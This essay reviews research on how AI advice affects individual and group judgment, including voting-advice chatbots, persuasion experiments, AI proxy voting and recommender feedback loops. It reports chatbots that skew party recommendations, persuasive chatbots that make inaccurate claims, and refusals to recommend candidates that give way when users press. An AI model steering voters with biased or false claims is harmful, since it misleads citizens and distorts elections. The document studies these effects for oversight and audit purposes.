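On a tax calculation, convergence is easy to interpret because people who started with opposite mistakes can both move toward the right answer. On questions about aims, convergence could mean that people noticed something they had overlooked, or that they moved toward a choice that suits them less well. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between tasks with a correct answer and tasks without one. Their participants also became more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves, but confidence is weak evidence that they had. In Shaw and Nave's experiment (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026), access to a chatbot raised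 people's confidence from 65% to 77% even though about half its answers were wrong.

When advice draws people's guesses closer together, the group's combined judgment can get worse even if individuals become more accurate. Suppose the new bus lines will carry 6,000 passengers a day. Half the residents guess 4,000 and half guess 8,000, so the average guess is right. A chatbot then tells everyone 7,500, and they all move halfway toward it, to 5,750 and 7,750. The gap between the two groups halves, and so does the average resident's error, from 2,000 to 1,000. But the average guess rises to 6,750, which is 750 too high. To tell whether advice helps a group, researchers therefore have to measure both how accurate each person is and how their errors combine.

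He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, measured both in two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical trainees learned to recognize lung cancer. In the main experiment, 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. They had AI help during the workshop, the diagnoses, both or neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

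The researchers calculated a common-error score for each group of 84. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in the group also got it wrong, then averaged these counts. They also used the trainees' answers to simulate committees of three that decided by majority vote. The last column of the table shows how much less accurate these committees were than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

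| When trainees had AI help | Individual accuracy | Common-error score | Committee accuracy | Loss from shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 47.1 | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees who had AI help shared fewer errors than those who had none, even though they all used the same AI. This is partly because more accurate people have fewer errors to share, but the errors also became less concentrated on the same scans. The score was 47 without AI and 26 with AI during the diagnoses. If every scan had been equally likely to mislead people, the difference would have been smaller, with scores of about 27 and 20.

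The AI seems to have corrected a mistake the trainees already shared. Committees without AI help called 41.5% of the benign scans malignant, compared with 13.2% for committees that had help during the diagnoses. The committees with help missed slightly more cancers, 21.6% instead of 17.5%. Trainees also usually rejected the AI's errors. Those who had help only during the diagnoses disagreed with the AI 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right, although the 67% figure is based on only five scans.

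AI help during the workshop alone made individuals and committees more accurate, but the loss from shared errors grew from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues suggest that this training led trainees to approach new scans more uniformly. The timing of AI help can matter as much as its accuracy. However, committees of three are a limited guide to large electorates, where shared errors matter only if they mislead a majority.

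### Too much reliance and too little

*Tool and tutor?* describes people who used advice selectively, but studies don't usually find this. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. To avoid both, people must be able to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people without this ability can still get good results from an accurate system by accepting everything it recommends.

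*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison here, found more under-reliance than over-reliance. It combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, news headlines, reviews and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. When people disagreed with the AI, they mostly stayed with their first judgment. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

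Shaw and Nave found the opposite in an experiment with 359 people. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer, and the chatbot gave either that answer or the right one. Participants consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one available solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one.

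The two sets of figures measure different things. Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. Shaw and Nave's 80% also includes people who would have given the tempting answer anyway, so it overstates how many the chatbot misled. Shaw and Nave's participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so mainly when they were unsure.

Conversation may also affect whether people follow AI advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people answered 30 difficult questions, discussed five of them with an advocate for one of the answers, and could then change their minds. Depending on the version, the advocate was a chatbot, a person or a one-line hint. When participants never learned the correct answers, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded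 them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each discussion, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that had always been right 67%. Conversations with the chatbot were much more persuasive than one-line hints.

Participants in these experiments committed to an answer before the chatbot argued with them, but judging first did not protect them from a persistent bad adviser. Feedback did protect them, although voters rarely get it.

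### Letting another person break ties

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This way, at least one human always supports the final decision.

Let p be the probability that each person is right and q the probability that the AI is right. If all three judge independently, the final decision is right with probability

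pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q.

The first term covers the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, so the final decision is right 82.6% of the time. This is better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%).

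A sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than in a majority vote with two people. If each person is right 70% of the time, the formula for the vote's accuracy simplifies to 0.49 + 0.42q, which is less than the AI's own accuracy, q, when q is above 84.5%. Above that level, the log-odds formula for weighting sources gives the AI more weight than both people together.

Suppose instead that people receive the AI's answer as advice and respond to disagreement as they did in the ten datasets. The 70% who start with the right answer always keep it if the AI agrees and keep it 80% of the time if the AI disagrees. The 30% who start with the wrong answer switch to the AI's answer 34% of the time when the AI is right. Their final accuracy is 0.56 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.34, or 75.4%, about seven points below the tie-break procedure. To match that procedure, people who start with the wrong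 answer would have to switch to the AI's correct answer 64% of the time, with no increase in how often people accept wrong advice.

In the actual data, the tie-break procedure did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, twice as often as people given its advice adopted it. But they overruled an incorrect AI only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given advice. The procedure still did better overall because the AIs were right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 12 points less accurate than advice, so it protects poorly against an AI that is often wrong or has been manipulated.

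The tie-break procedure generally kept its advantage when the AI explained its advice. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of advice with explanations, and the procedure was more accurate than 11 of them, about equal to two and less accurate than three. Those three all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so they were close to guessing and could add little as tie-breakers.

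These results come from recombining answers that people had already given, and no group used the procedure itself. A person who knew that an AI and a colleague had disagreed might judge differently. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, though it can still save labor compared with human committees. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with majorities of three people on six datasets. The procedure was 2 to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was even more accurate on all six, so the case for including people there rests on accountability rather than accuracy.

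### Judging first in an election

A voter cannot copy this procedure exactly. A neighbor who broke the tie would have the final say over somebody else's vote, and an answer that suits a shopkeeper's aims might not suit a tenant's. The procedure works better for questions of fact, such as whether a claim in an official voter guide is true.

It would also cause a problem if millions of people used it with the same AI. The table assumes a large electorate in which each person alone is right 70% of the time and a shared AI is right 80% of the time. The second row uses the 34% and 80% rates from the ten datasets, and the third assumes every voter has a separate tie-breaker.

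| How each voter decides | One voter's accuracy | Share of correct votes if the AI is right | Share of correct votes if the AI is wrong | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 70% | 70% | almost 100% |
| Judges, then sees the AI's advice | 75% | 80% | 56% | almost 100% |
| Tie-break procedure | 83% | 91% | 49% | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The tie-break procedure is best for one voter, but it makes the majority wrong whenever the AI is wrong. When the AI is wrong, a voter is right only if both the voter and the tie-breaker are right, which happens 49% of the time. Stubborn advice-takers are less accurate as individuals, but 56% of them still vote correctly when the AI is wrong, so the majority is right. Under-reliance can therefore prevent a wrong election result, even though it looks like a defect in a doctor's office.

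This protection disappears if too few voters start with the right answer or too many abandon it when the AI disagrees. If 80% of those who start with the right answer keep it when the AI opposes them, more than 62.5% of voters must start with it for a majority to end up right. If a persuasive conversation changed the minds of 48% of them, as the consistently wrong chatbot did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, more than 96% of voters would have to start with the right answer.

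Forming an opinion first limits a shared adviser's influence but does not make people's judgments independent. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then moved about 40% of the way toward it, whether it came from an AI or a human expert. If everyone moves 40% of the way toward the same forecast, so does the group's average. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of a person's confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, though the analysis covered only 27 people. On an unfamiliar ballot measure, people who are unsure of their first opinion may therefore be easily swayed.

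A citizens' assembly could keep its members' judgments separate from the AI's by collecting their votes on a factual question before anyone sees the AI's answer. It could then count the AI's answer as one more vote, or reopen the discussion if the AI disagreed with the majority. A general election, by contrast, counts only the votes people cast after hearing from all their advisers.

### Knowing when one does not know

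A person who judges first may also conclude that they don't know the answer. In a referendum, they can then leave the question blank, which favors neither side. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to study when people say they don't know. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

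In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a later one, AI access reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI only to 17%. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines.

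The questions were designed to make the AI fail, so these figures do not measure how often chatbots mislead people. But they show that people can stop admitting ignorance when an answer is available. If the same happened with ballot measures, a chatbot could turn many blank answers into votes for the side it favored, even if it changed nobody's existing opinion.

### Whether the skill of judging survives

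The effects described so far occur while the AI is available. Retained judgment, the ability to judge without it, may change more slowly. He and colleagues review several studies in which people did worse once AI help ended. School students given complete solutions to mathematics problems later did worse without them. Programmers who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools understood the tools less well afterward. In an experiment on reasoning and reading comprehension, people were also less willing to persist once the help ended, and the decline was concentrated among those who had asked for direct solutions. Shaw and Nave cite similar evidence that doctors who used AI during endoscopies lost skill.

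But in He and colleagues' own second experiment, seeing complete answers from the AI did not stop trainees from learning. One group had AI help with 15 scans and then diagnosed another 15 without it. They correctly diagnosed 87.7% of the later scans, compared with 77.8% for a group that had never had help. They also shared fewer errors, and their simulated committees lost 2.6 points to shared errors, compared with 5.2 for the other group.

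He and colleagues point to two likely reasons. The scan stayed in view beside the AI's answer, so trainees could connect the two, and prizes for the best performers gave them a reason to try. Many chatbot conversations about politics lack both conditions. A voter may read a summary of the bus measure without seeing its text, and no one rewards voters for understanding the measure. The experiment was also short, so it cannot show what happens to people's judgment after years of asking chatbots about politics.

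### Designs that make people think

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is one of several designs meant to prevent automatic acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) called these designs "cognitive forcing functions" and reported that they can reduce over-reliance. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's research, people were far more likely to override the AI's wrong answers when they earned money for accuracy and learned their result after each question, but faulty answers still reduced their accuracy. The summary also suggests that chatbots could flag their own uncertainty or prompt users to verify an answer before accepting it.

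Explaining the AI's advice more fully is a less reliable remedy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, so people who always followed it would have been right 75% of the time too. When people saw only its overall recommendation, they correctly followed or overrode it in 61.8% of cases. Adding explanations and separate advice based on each type of data raised this to 66.9%, but people had become more willing to follow the AI without getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

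Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. One possible reason is that they checked each ruling against separate legal requirements instead of accepting or rejecting an overall verdict. A chatbot could similarly divide the bus measure into questions about its cost, its routes and when the tax ends, and ask the tenant to answer each one before giving its own answer.

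## Chatbots asked how to vote, and how far they can move voters

Some people already go through a whole ballot with a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours discussing the midterm elections with ChatGPT. It would not tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. One Senate candidate had published little about immigration, and ChatGPT left her position open instead of assuming that she agreed with her party. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes another voter, who used a chatbot because he had neither the time nor the wish to do his usual research.

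### How many people ask

De León, Votta and colleagues report on a survey of 1,220 citizens before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025. In it, 10% said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13% said they might and 77% said they were unlikely to. The likely share was 17% among people under 35 and 6% among those aged 55 and over. The researchers extrapolate to 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be about 1.3 million. These figures measure intentions, so they don't show how many people asked an AI tool or followed its advice.

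Before Britain's local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. The American figures measure this less directly. NPR cites a Pew survey in which about half of adults used chatbots and 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them, but the searches could be about anything. The newsletter Anchor Change reports a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Their most common purposes were summarizing news or political topics (44%) and checking claims (43%).

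Chatbots are not yet reliable enough for checking claims about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported a 90% failure rate, which includes answers it judged biased or poorly sourced. Answers can also differ between users, which makes them hard to audit. The political scientist Adam Berinsky and colleagues at MIT are tracking this, but told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

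### How a voting advice application computes a match

Long before chatbots, voters in Europe could use voting advice applications, which compare a voter's questionnaire answers with party positions and rank the parties. Germans used the best-known one, the Wahl-O-Mat, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election, according to *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025).

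The ranking comes from a fixed formula. In the version that Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use as a benchmark, the distance between a voter and party j is

Σ wₖ × |xₖ − zⱼₖ|,

where xₖ is the voter's position on issue k, zⱼₖ is the party's position and wₖ is the issue's importance to the voter. The party with the smallest total is the best match. The table applies the formula to an invented voter and three invented parties, with positions from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. Higher positions mean more taxes and services, less immigration, and growth before climate.

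| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Immigration | 9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Climate and growth | 8 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Weighted distance | | | 10 | 20 | 52 |

Party A is the best match, and a voter who doubts this can redo the sum. The makers still influence the result through their choice of questions. Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, a leaflet for Dutch voters, explains that voting advice applications can give different advice partly because they cover largely different topics, and suggests filling in more than one.

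Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which people who used these applications knew more about politics, were more interested in it and were more likely to vote. But users tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics, so a simple comparison with non-users exaggerates the effect. A meta-analysis of 22 studies by Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz (2021) found positive average effects on turnout, vote choice and knowledge, but the effects were weaker in randomized experiments than in surveys. The applications therefore probably help somewhat, but they mostly reach people who already follow politics and need little help.

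### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether ordinary chatbots could do the same job. Its researchers used statements from two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to build voter profiles that fitted the various parties. They then asked four chatbots for the three parties that suited each profile best. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and that there were 1,500 invented profiles.

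Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. If the profiles had been spread evenly over 15 parties, those two would have been the right answer for only 13% of profiles.

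The authority's later report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for progressive profiles and the PVV for conservative ones, and almost never recommended parties in the center. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first, even for profiles that matched their views exactly.

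That last result is the most damaging, because a profile that agrees with one party on everything is the easiest case. Real voters hold mixtures of opinions that no party shares, and reasonable advisers could disagree about which party suits them.

### Why most voters could gain from a biased adviser

Atkinson and Saproza reach a more favorable conclusion with real voters. They used a survey taken after the 2025 German federal election, in which people gave their positions on taxes, immigration and climate and rated the importance of each. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the answers of 6,022 people who had voted and told it to name the party each should have chosen. Then they compared its choice with each person's actual vote and with the party that matched best under the formula above, based on political scientists' ratings of where the parties stand.

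For just over half of these voters, Gemini named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. For more than a third it named the same party, and for about 12% it named one further from their views. The predicted gain was larger among groups that voting advice applications seldom reach. It was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

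Yet Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to 19% and just under 15% of people had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to less than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula.

Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose the voter in the table had voted for Party C, at a distance of 52, and a chatbot recommends Party B, at 20. Party B is a much closer match than Party C, but the advice is still wrong because Party A is at 10. If the chatbot makes this mistake with many voters, most of them end up with a closer match than before, but Party B gets votes that should have gone to Party A. Similarly, in Germany, most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula would have matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP.

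Gemini missed the best match for 32% of voters. About 12% received a party further from their views than the one they had voted for, so the other 20% received one that was at least as close, but not the closest. A comparison with past votes counts this 20% as unharmed. The Dutch authority compared the advice with a perfect match, so it would have counted all of them as failures.

The study's design also accounts for part of the gain. Gemini had information on three issues, and Atkinson and Saproza measured success on the same three. Someone who chose a party for its pension policy or its leader would look badly matched, and following Gemini would look like an improvement. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and present the result as a proof of concept. It is also unclear whether Gemini could see how each person voted. They write that it received only preferences and priorities, but they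 list the party each person voted for among the columns of the dataset they prepared for upload. If Gemini could see the vote, its agreement with that vote may be too high.

Nobody knows why Gemini favored the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the party's notoriety gives it more space in the training data, that Gemini may place the Christian Democrats closer to the center than the experts do, or that it matches voters to parties by a different rule. Under a "directional" rule, voters prefer the party that takes their side most forcefully. A common version multiplies the voter's and the party's distances from the midpoint of each scale, so agreement counts for more when both are far from the center. With the same importance weights, this rule gives Party B in the table a score of 100 and Party A a score of 40. A directional rule would explain the surplus for the AfD, but it should also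 have favored Die Linke on the left, which Gemini recommended too rarely. Prominence fits both countries somewhat better, since smaller parties got too few recommendations in each. Erikson reports that in a follow-up by the Dutch authority before the March 2026 municipal elections, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, which also fits this explanation.

The effect on an election would depend on how many people follow the advice. If a tenth of German voters did, and they resembled the sample, the AfD's share would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. Following the formula on the same three issues would account for 0.4 points of that. The remaining point would come from Gemini's own leaning and would count as steering in the sense used here, whether or not anyone at Google intended it.

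### Chatbots built for voting advice

Zhu and colleagues combined the two kinds of tool. Their chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first answered open questions about the 2024 European election. It then presented policy statements one at a time, explained how the user's answer compared with the positions of parties they had selected, and ended with a ranking. In total, 331 Germans used it, typically for about ten minutes, and 39% completed all ten statements.

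Participants found it easy to use and liked its simple language. Those with less education were more likely to feel informed. Many said it made them reflect on their views or find reasons for them, without necessarily changing their opinions. But the study had no comparison group, and people can feel informed without knowing more. The participants were also unusual. Their median age was 30, they leaned left, and 88% had used the Wahl-O-Mat before, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

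The chatbot relied on what GPT-4o had learned in training and did not look up party programs. Participants said they distrusted it partly because it did not disclose its sources. According to co-developer Schimpf (Euronews, 2025), Wahl.Chat, another German project, instead answers from the parties' manifestos, attributes each claim to the party and tells the user when a manifesto does not cover the question. This makes factual answers easier to check, though someone still has to decide which passages to quote.

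Poorly built tools can be worse than a general chatbot. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI-generated voting aids were recommending parties that were not standing. The creator of one aid, the Claude-based keus.nl, took it offline, according to the interior minister's reply to a member of parliament (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*).

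### Chatbots told to persuade

None of these chatbots had instructions to favor a party. Three studies from 2025 examined what happens when a chatbot does.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point preference scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved around 10 points toward that candidate. Erikson notes that some Americans and Canadians changed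 the vote they had planned.

The chatbots persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, and in Poland they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. But some of the claims were false, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults to find out what makes such a chatbot persuasive (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Science, 2025). Tailoring the message to the individual added little. Additional training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instructions told the model to use as much information as possible.

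The methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate, across 466,769 claims that the researchers checked. The chatbot designed for the greatest effect moved people's agreement by about 16 points out of 100, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' original effect remained.

Someone who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 on an attitude scale still opposes the measure, so a 10-point shift does not mean that one voter in ten changes sides. Participants also agreed to take part and read what the chatbot wrote, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. In a real campaign, both sides can use chatbots, and their effects might partly cancel out, as those of advertisements do.

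That protection is missing when people consult an adviser for other reasons and it leans to one side. Fisher and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on little-known policies and to divide a city budget, with a chatbot available for questions. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to answer as a committed partisan of one side or as a neutral citizen. On average, people moved toward the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak. The sample was small, and people had few firm opinions to defend because the policies were obscure, as many local ballot measures are.

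### Informing and steering

A voter who changes their mind after consulting an adviser may have learned something or may have followed the adviser's leaning, and the adviser's instructions help to tell which. Johnson's chatbot compared candidates by criteria that Johnson supplied, so if it made Johnson change sides, the new choice would at least rest on those criteria. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments had a candidate to promote before the conversation began, and would have promoted the same one whatever the voter wanted.

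Persuasion by accurate facts is harder to judge. A Trump supporter who learned something true about Harris's tax plans may have made a better-informed choice. But the chatbot was selecting facts for one side, like the chatbot that left out the tenant's bus line. An experiment could separate informing from steering by giving similar voters a chatbot instructed to present the most relevant facts on both sides. If both groups ended up with similar views, the one-sided chatbot mainly informed its users. Any difference between the groups would measure how far its selection of facts had steered them.

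However, reading a chatbot's instructions can uncover only deliberate steering. Gemini favored the AfD even though its task was neutral. An ordinary chatbot may also flatter its users, although Conlon and Schwardmann found that this does not necessarily increase polarization. Auditors therefore have to check both what a chatbot recommends and what its developer told it to do.

### AI votes for absent citizens

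A chatbot that can predict which party suits a voter could in principle vote on behalf of people who stay at home. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated this by having language models play more than 50,000 voters, and compared their choices with human choices in 363 real elections. The AI choices were more consistent with the human ones on simple majority ballots than on ballots that asked for complicated rankings.

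The results depended on both the counting rule and the quality of the AI's predictions. Proportional rules such as "equal shares", which some cities use when residents vote on a budget, gave fairer outcomes and represented likely abstainers better. Equal shares gives each voter control of an equal part of the money and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. With 100 residents and $100,000, each controls $1,000, so 30 supporters can fund a $30,000 playground even if the other 70 would rather repair roads. A mistake about one absent resident misdirects at most $1,000, which may help explain why the rule tolerates AI errors well.

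A small bias matters more in a yes-or-no vote. Suppose 60% of citizens vote on the bus measure and 52% of them support it. An AI votes on behalf of the other 40%, who would have split the same way, but a slight bias in its predictions gives the measure only 45% of their votes. Total support falls to 49.2% and the measure fails. Because a single model casts all the missing votes, its errors do not cancel out as independent voters' errors would.

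Advising citizens also differs in principle from voting for absent ones, who lose the final say unless they have authorized the AI and can correct its vote. Some of them may have stayed at home because they did not know enough to choose or wanted to support nobody, and a predicted vote would hide that.

### Rules for voting advice, and the case for refusal

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. The Dutch authority has asked companies to prevent their chatbots from giving it, and wants AI systems that do give it to meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency. The EU's AI Act already classifies systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk. But in March 2026 the minister, Heerma, told Bikker that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids, and that national law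 offered too little basis for regulating general chatbots used for this purpose. The government had also stayed away from voting aids in the past to remain neutral in elections. Heerma was considering whether that should change, and in the meantime was talking to the companies and warning voters.

The main arguments for refusal are that outsiders can't check how a chatbot reached its advice and that any bias would affect everyone who asks. A voter can recalculate the match in a voting advice application, and journalists can criticize its questions, but nobody outside Google can trace why Gemini preferred the AfD. Companies might also start to profit from the advice. Erikson points out that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and that a chatbot could include sponsored political content in its answers. Where good alternatives exist, as in Germany and the Netherlands, voters lose little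 if a chatbot refuses and refers them to one.

Voters lose more from it where no such tool exists, as in many local races, or if they would never fill in a questionnaire. Atkinson and Saproza's estimates suggest that these voters may have the most to gain. Erikson therefore opposes a ban like Brazil's and proposes disclosure of political advertising in chatbots, mandatory internal company policies on voting advice, and independent audits. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, similarly recommend monitoring the use of generative AI in elections, and call for public alternatives to the large companies' systems.

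Chatbots' refusals to recommend candidates have also been unreliable so far. OpenAI announced in 2024 that ChatGPT would not recommend candidates even when asked, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the chatbots they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed. The Dutch authority found that companies' safeguards often failed. If a safeguard fails when people keep asking, it mainly stops those who ask once, and the rest get advice that the company does not officially offer and so has less reason to test.

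Audits need a standard for good advice. People can dispute which formula to use, but some tests require little agreement on it. A chatbot should recommend only parties that are standing, state their positions correctly and recognize when a voter agrees with one party on everything. In the Dutch test, popular chatbots failed the last of these requirements in 2025.

A chatbot could also use a published formula to match voters with parties. It would explain the issues in plain language, help voters express their positions and priorities, and pass these to the formula, which would rank the parties using party positions that anyone could inspect. Voters could correct a position the chatbot had misunderstood, or give an issue more or less weight and see whether the ranking changed. Any unexplained preference the chatbot had for one party would no longer enter the ranking directly, but the chatbot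 could still influence voters through its explanations, so auditors would have to check those too.

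## What experiments with recommender systems show about independent choice

Chatbots have been advising voters for only a few years. Recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts, news or products each user sees, have influenced people's choices for much longer, and some experiments have followed thousands of users for weeks. In simpler experiments, researchers showed people what others had chosen or guessed. Both kinds of experiment show what can happen to independent judgment when many people see the same information.

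### Learning from clicks

A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or share each available item. It puts the items with the highest predictions at the top, records what the user does, and uses the record to improve its next predictions. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) call this a feedback loop because the recommendations influence the choices the system later learns from.

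Such a loop can reinforce its own mistakes. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a simulation of software that sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find more crime there because that is where they are looking. Their reports go back into the software, which sends them to the same districts again, and the recorded crimes end up distributed unrealistically across the city. Similarly, a feed that rarely shows a user local news collects little data on whether that user would read it.

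A recommender learns from users' reactions, and people often click on things they would not, on reflection, be glad to have seen. An adviser that weights sources by their track record also learns from feedback, but that feedback comes from events, such as whether a bus line opens on time, which do not depend on whether readers liked the forecast.

Suppose a feed can show the tenant either an angry post about the bus tax or a map of the new routes. The tenant clicks on the angry post 12% of the time and on the map 5% of the time, but on reflection would find the map worth seeing on 60% of visits and the angry post on only 20%. A no-regret algorithm that counts clicks will soon show the angry post almost every time. Over 1,000 visits, it will collect nearly 120 clicks, compared with 50 for the map, but it will provide only about 200 worthwhile items when it could have provided 600. Its regret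 on clicks approaches zero per visit, while its regret on what the tenant would endorse approaches 0.4. More click data would not close this gap, because clicks don't measure what the tenant would endorse.

### Seeing what others chose

Many websites also show how popular each item is. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how this affects people's choices. On their website, 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

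All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, so they could differ only through chance and later participants' responses to earlier choices. In every world, songs' success was more unequal than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues report that the songs independent listeners preferred rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

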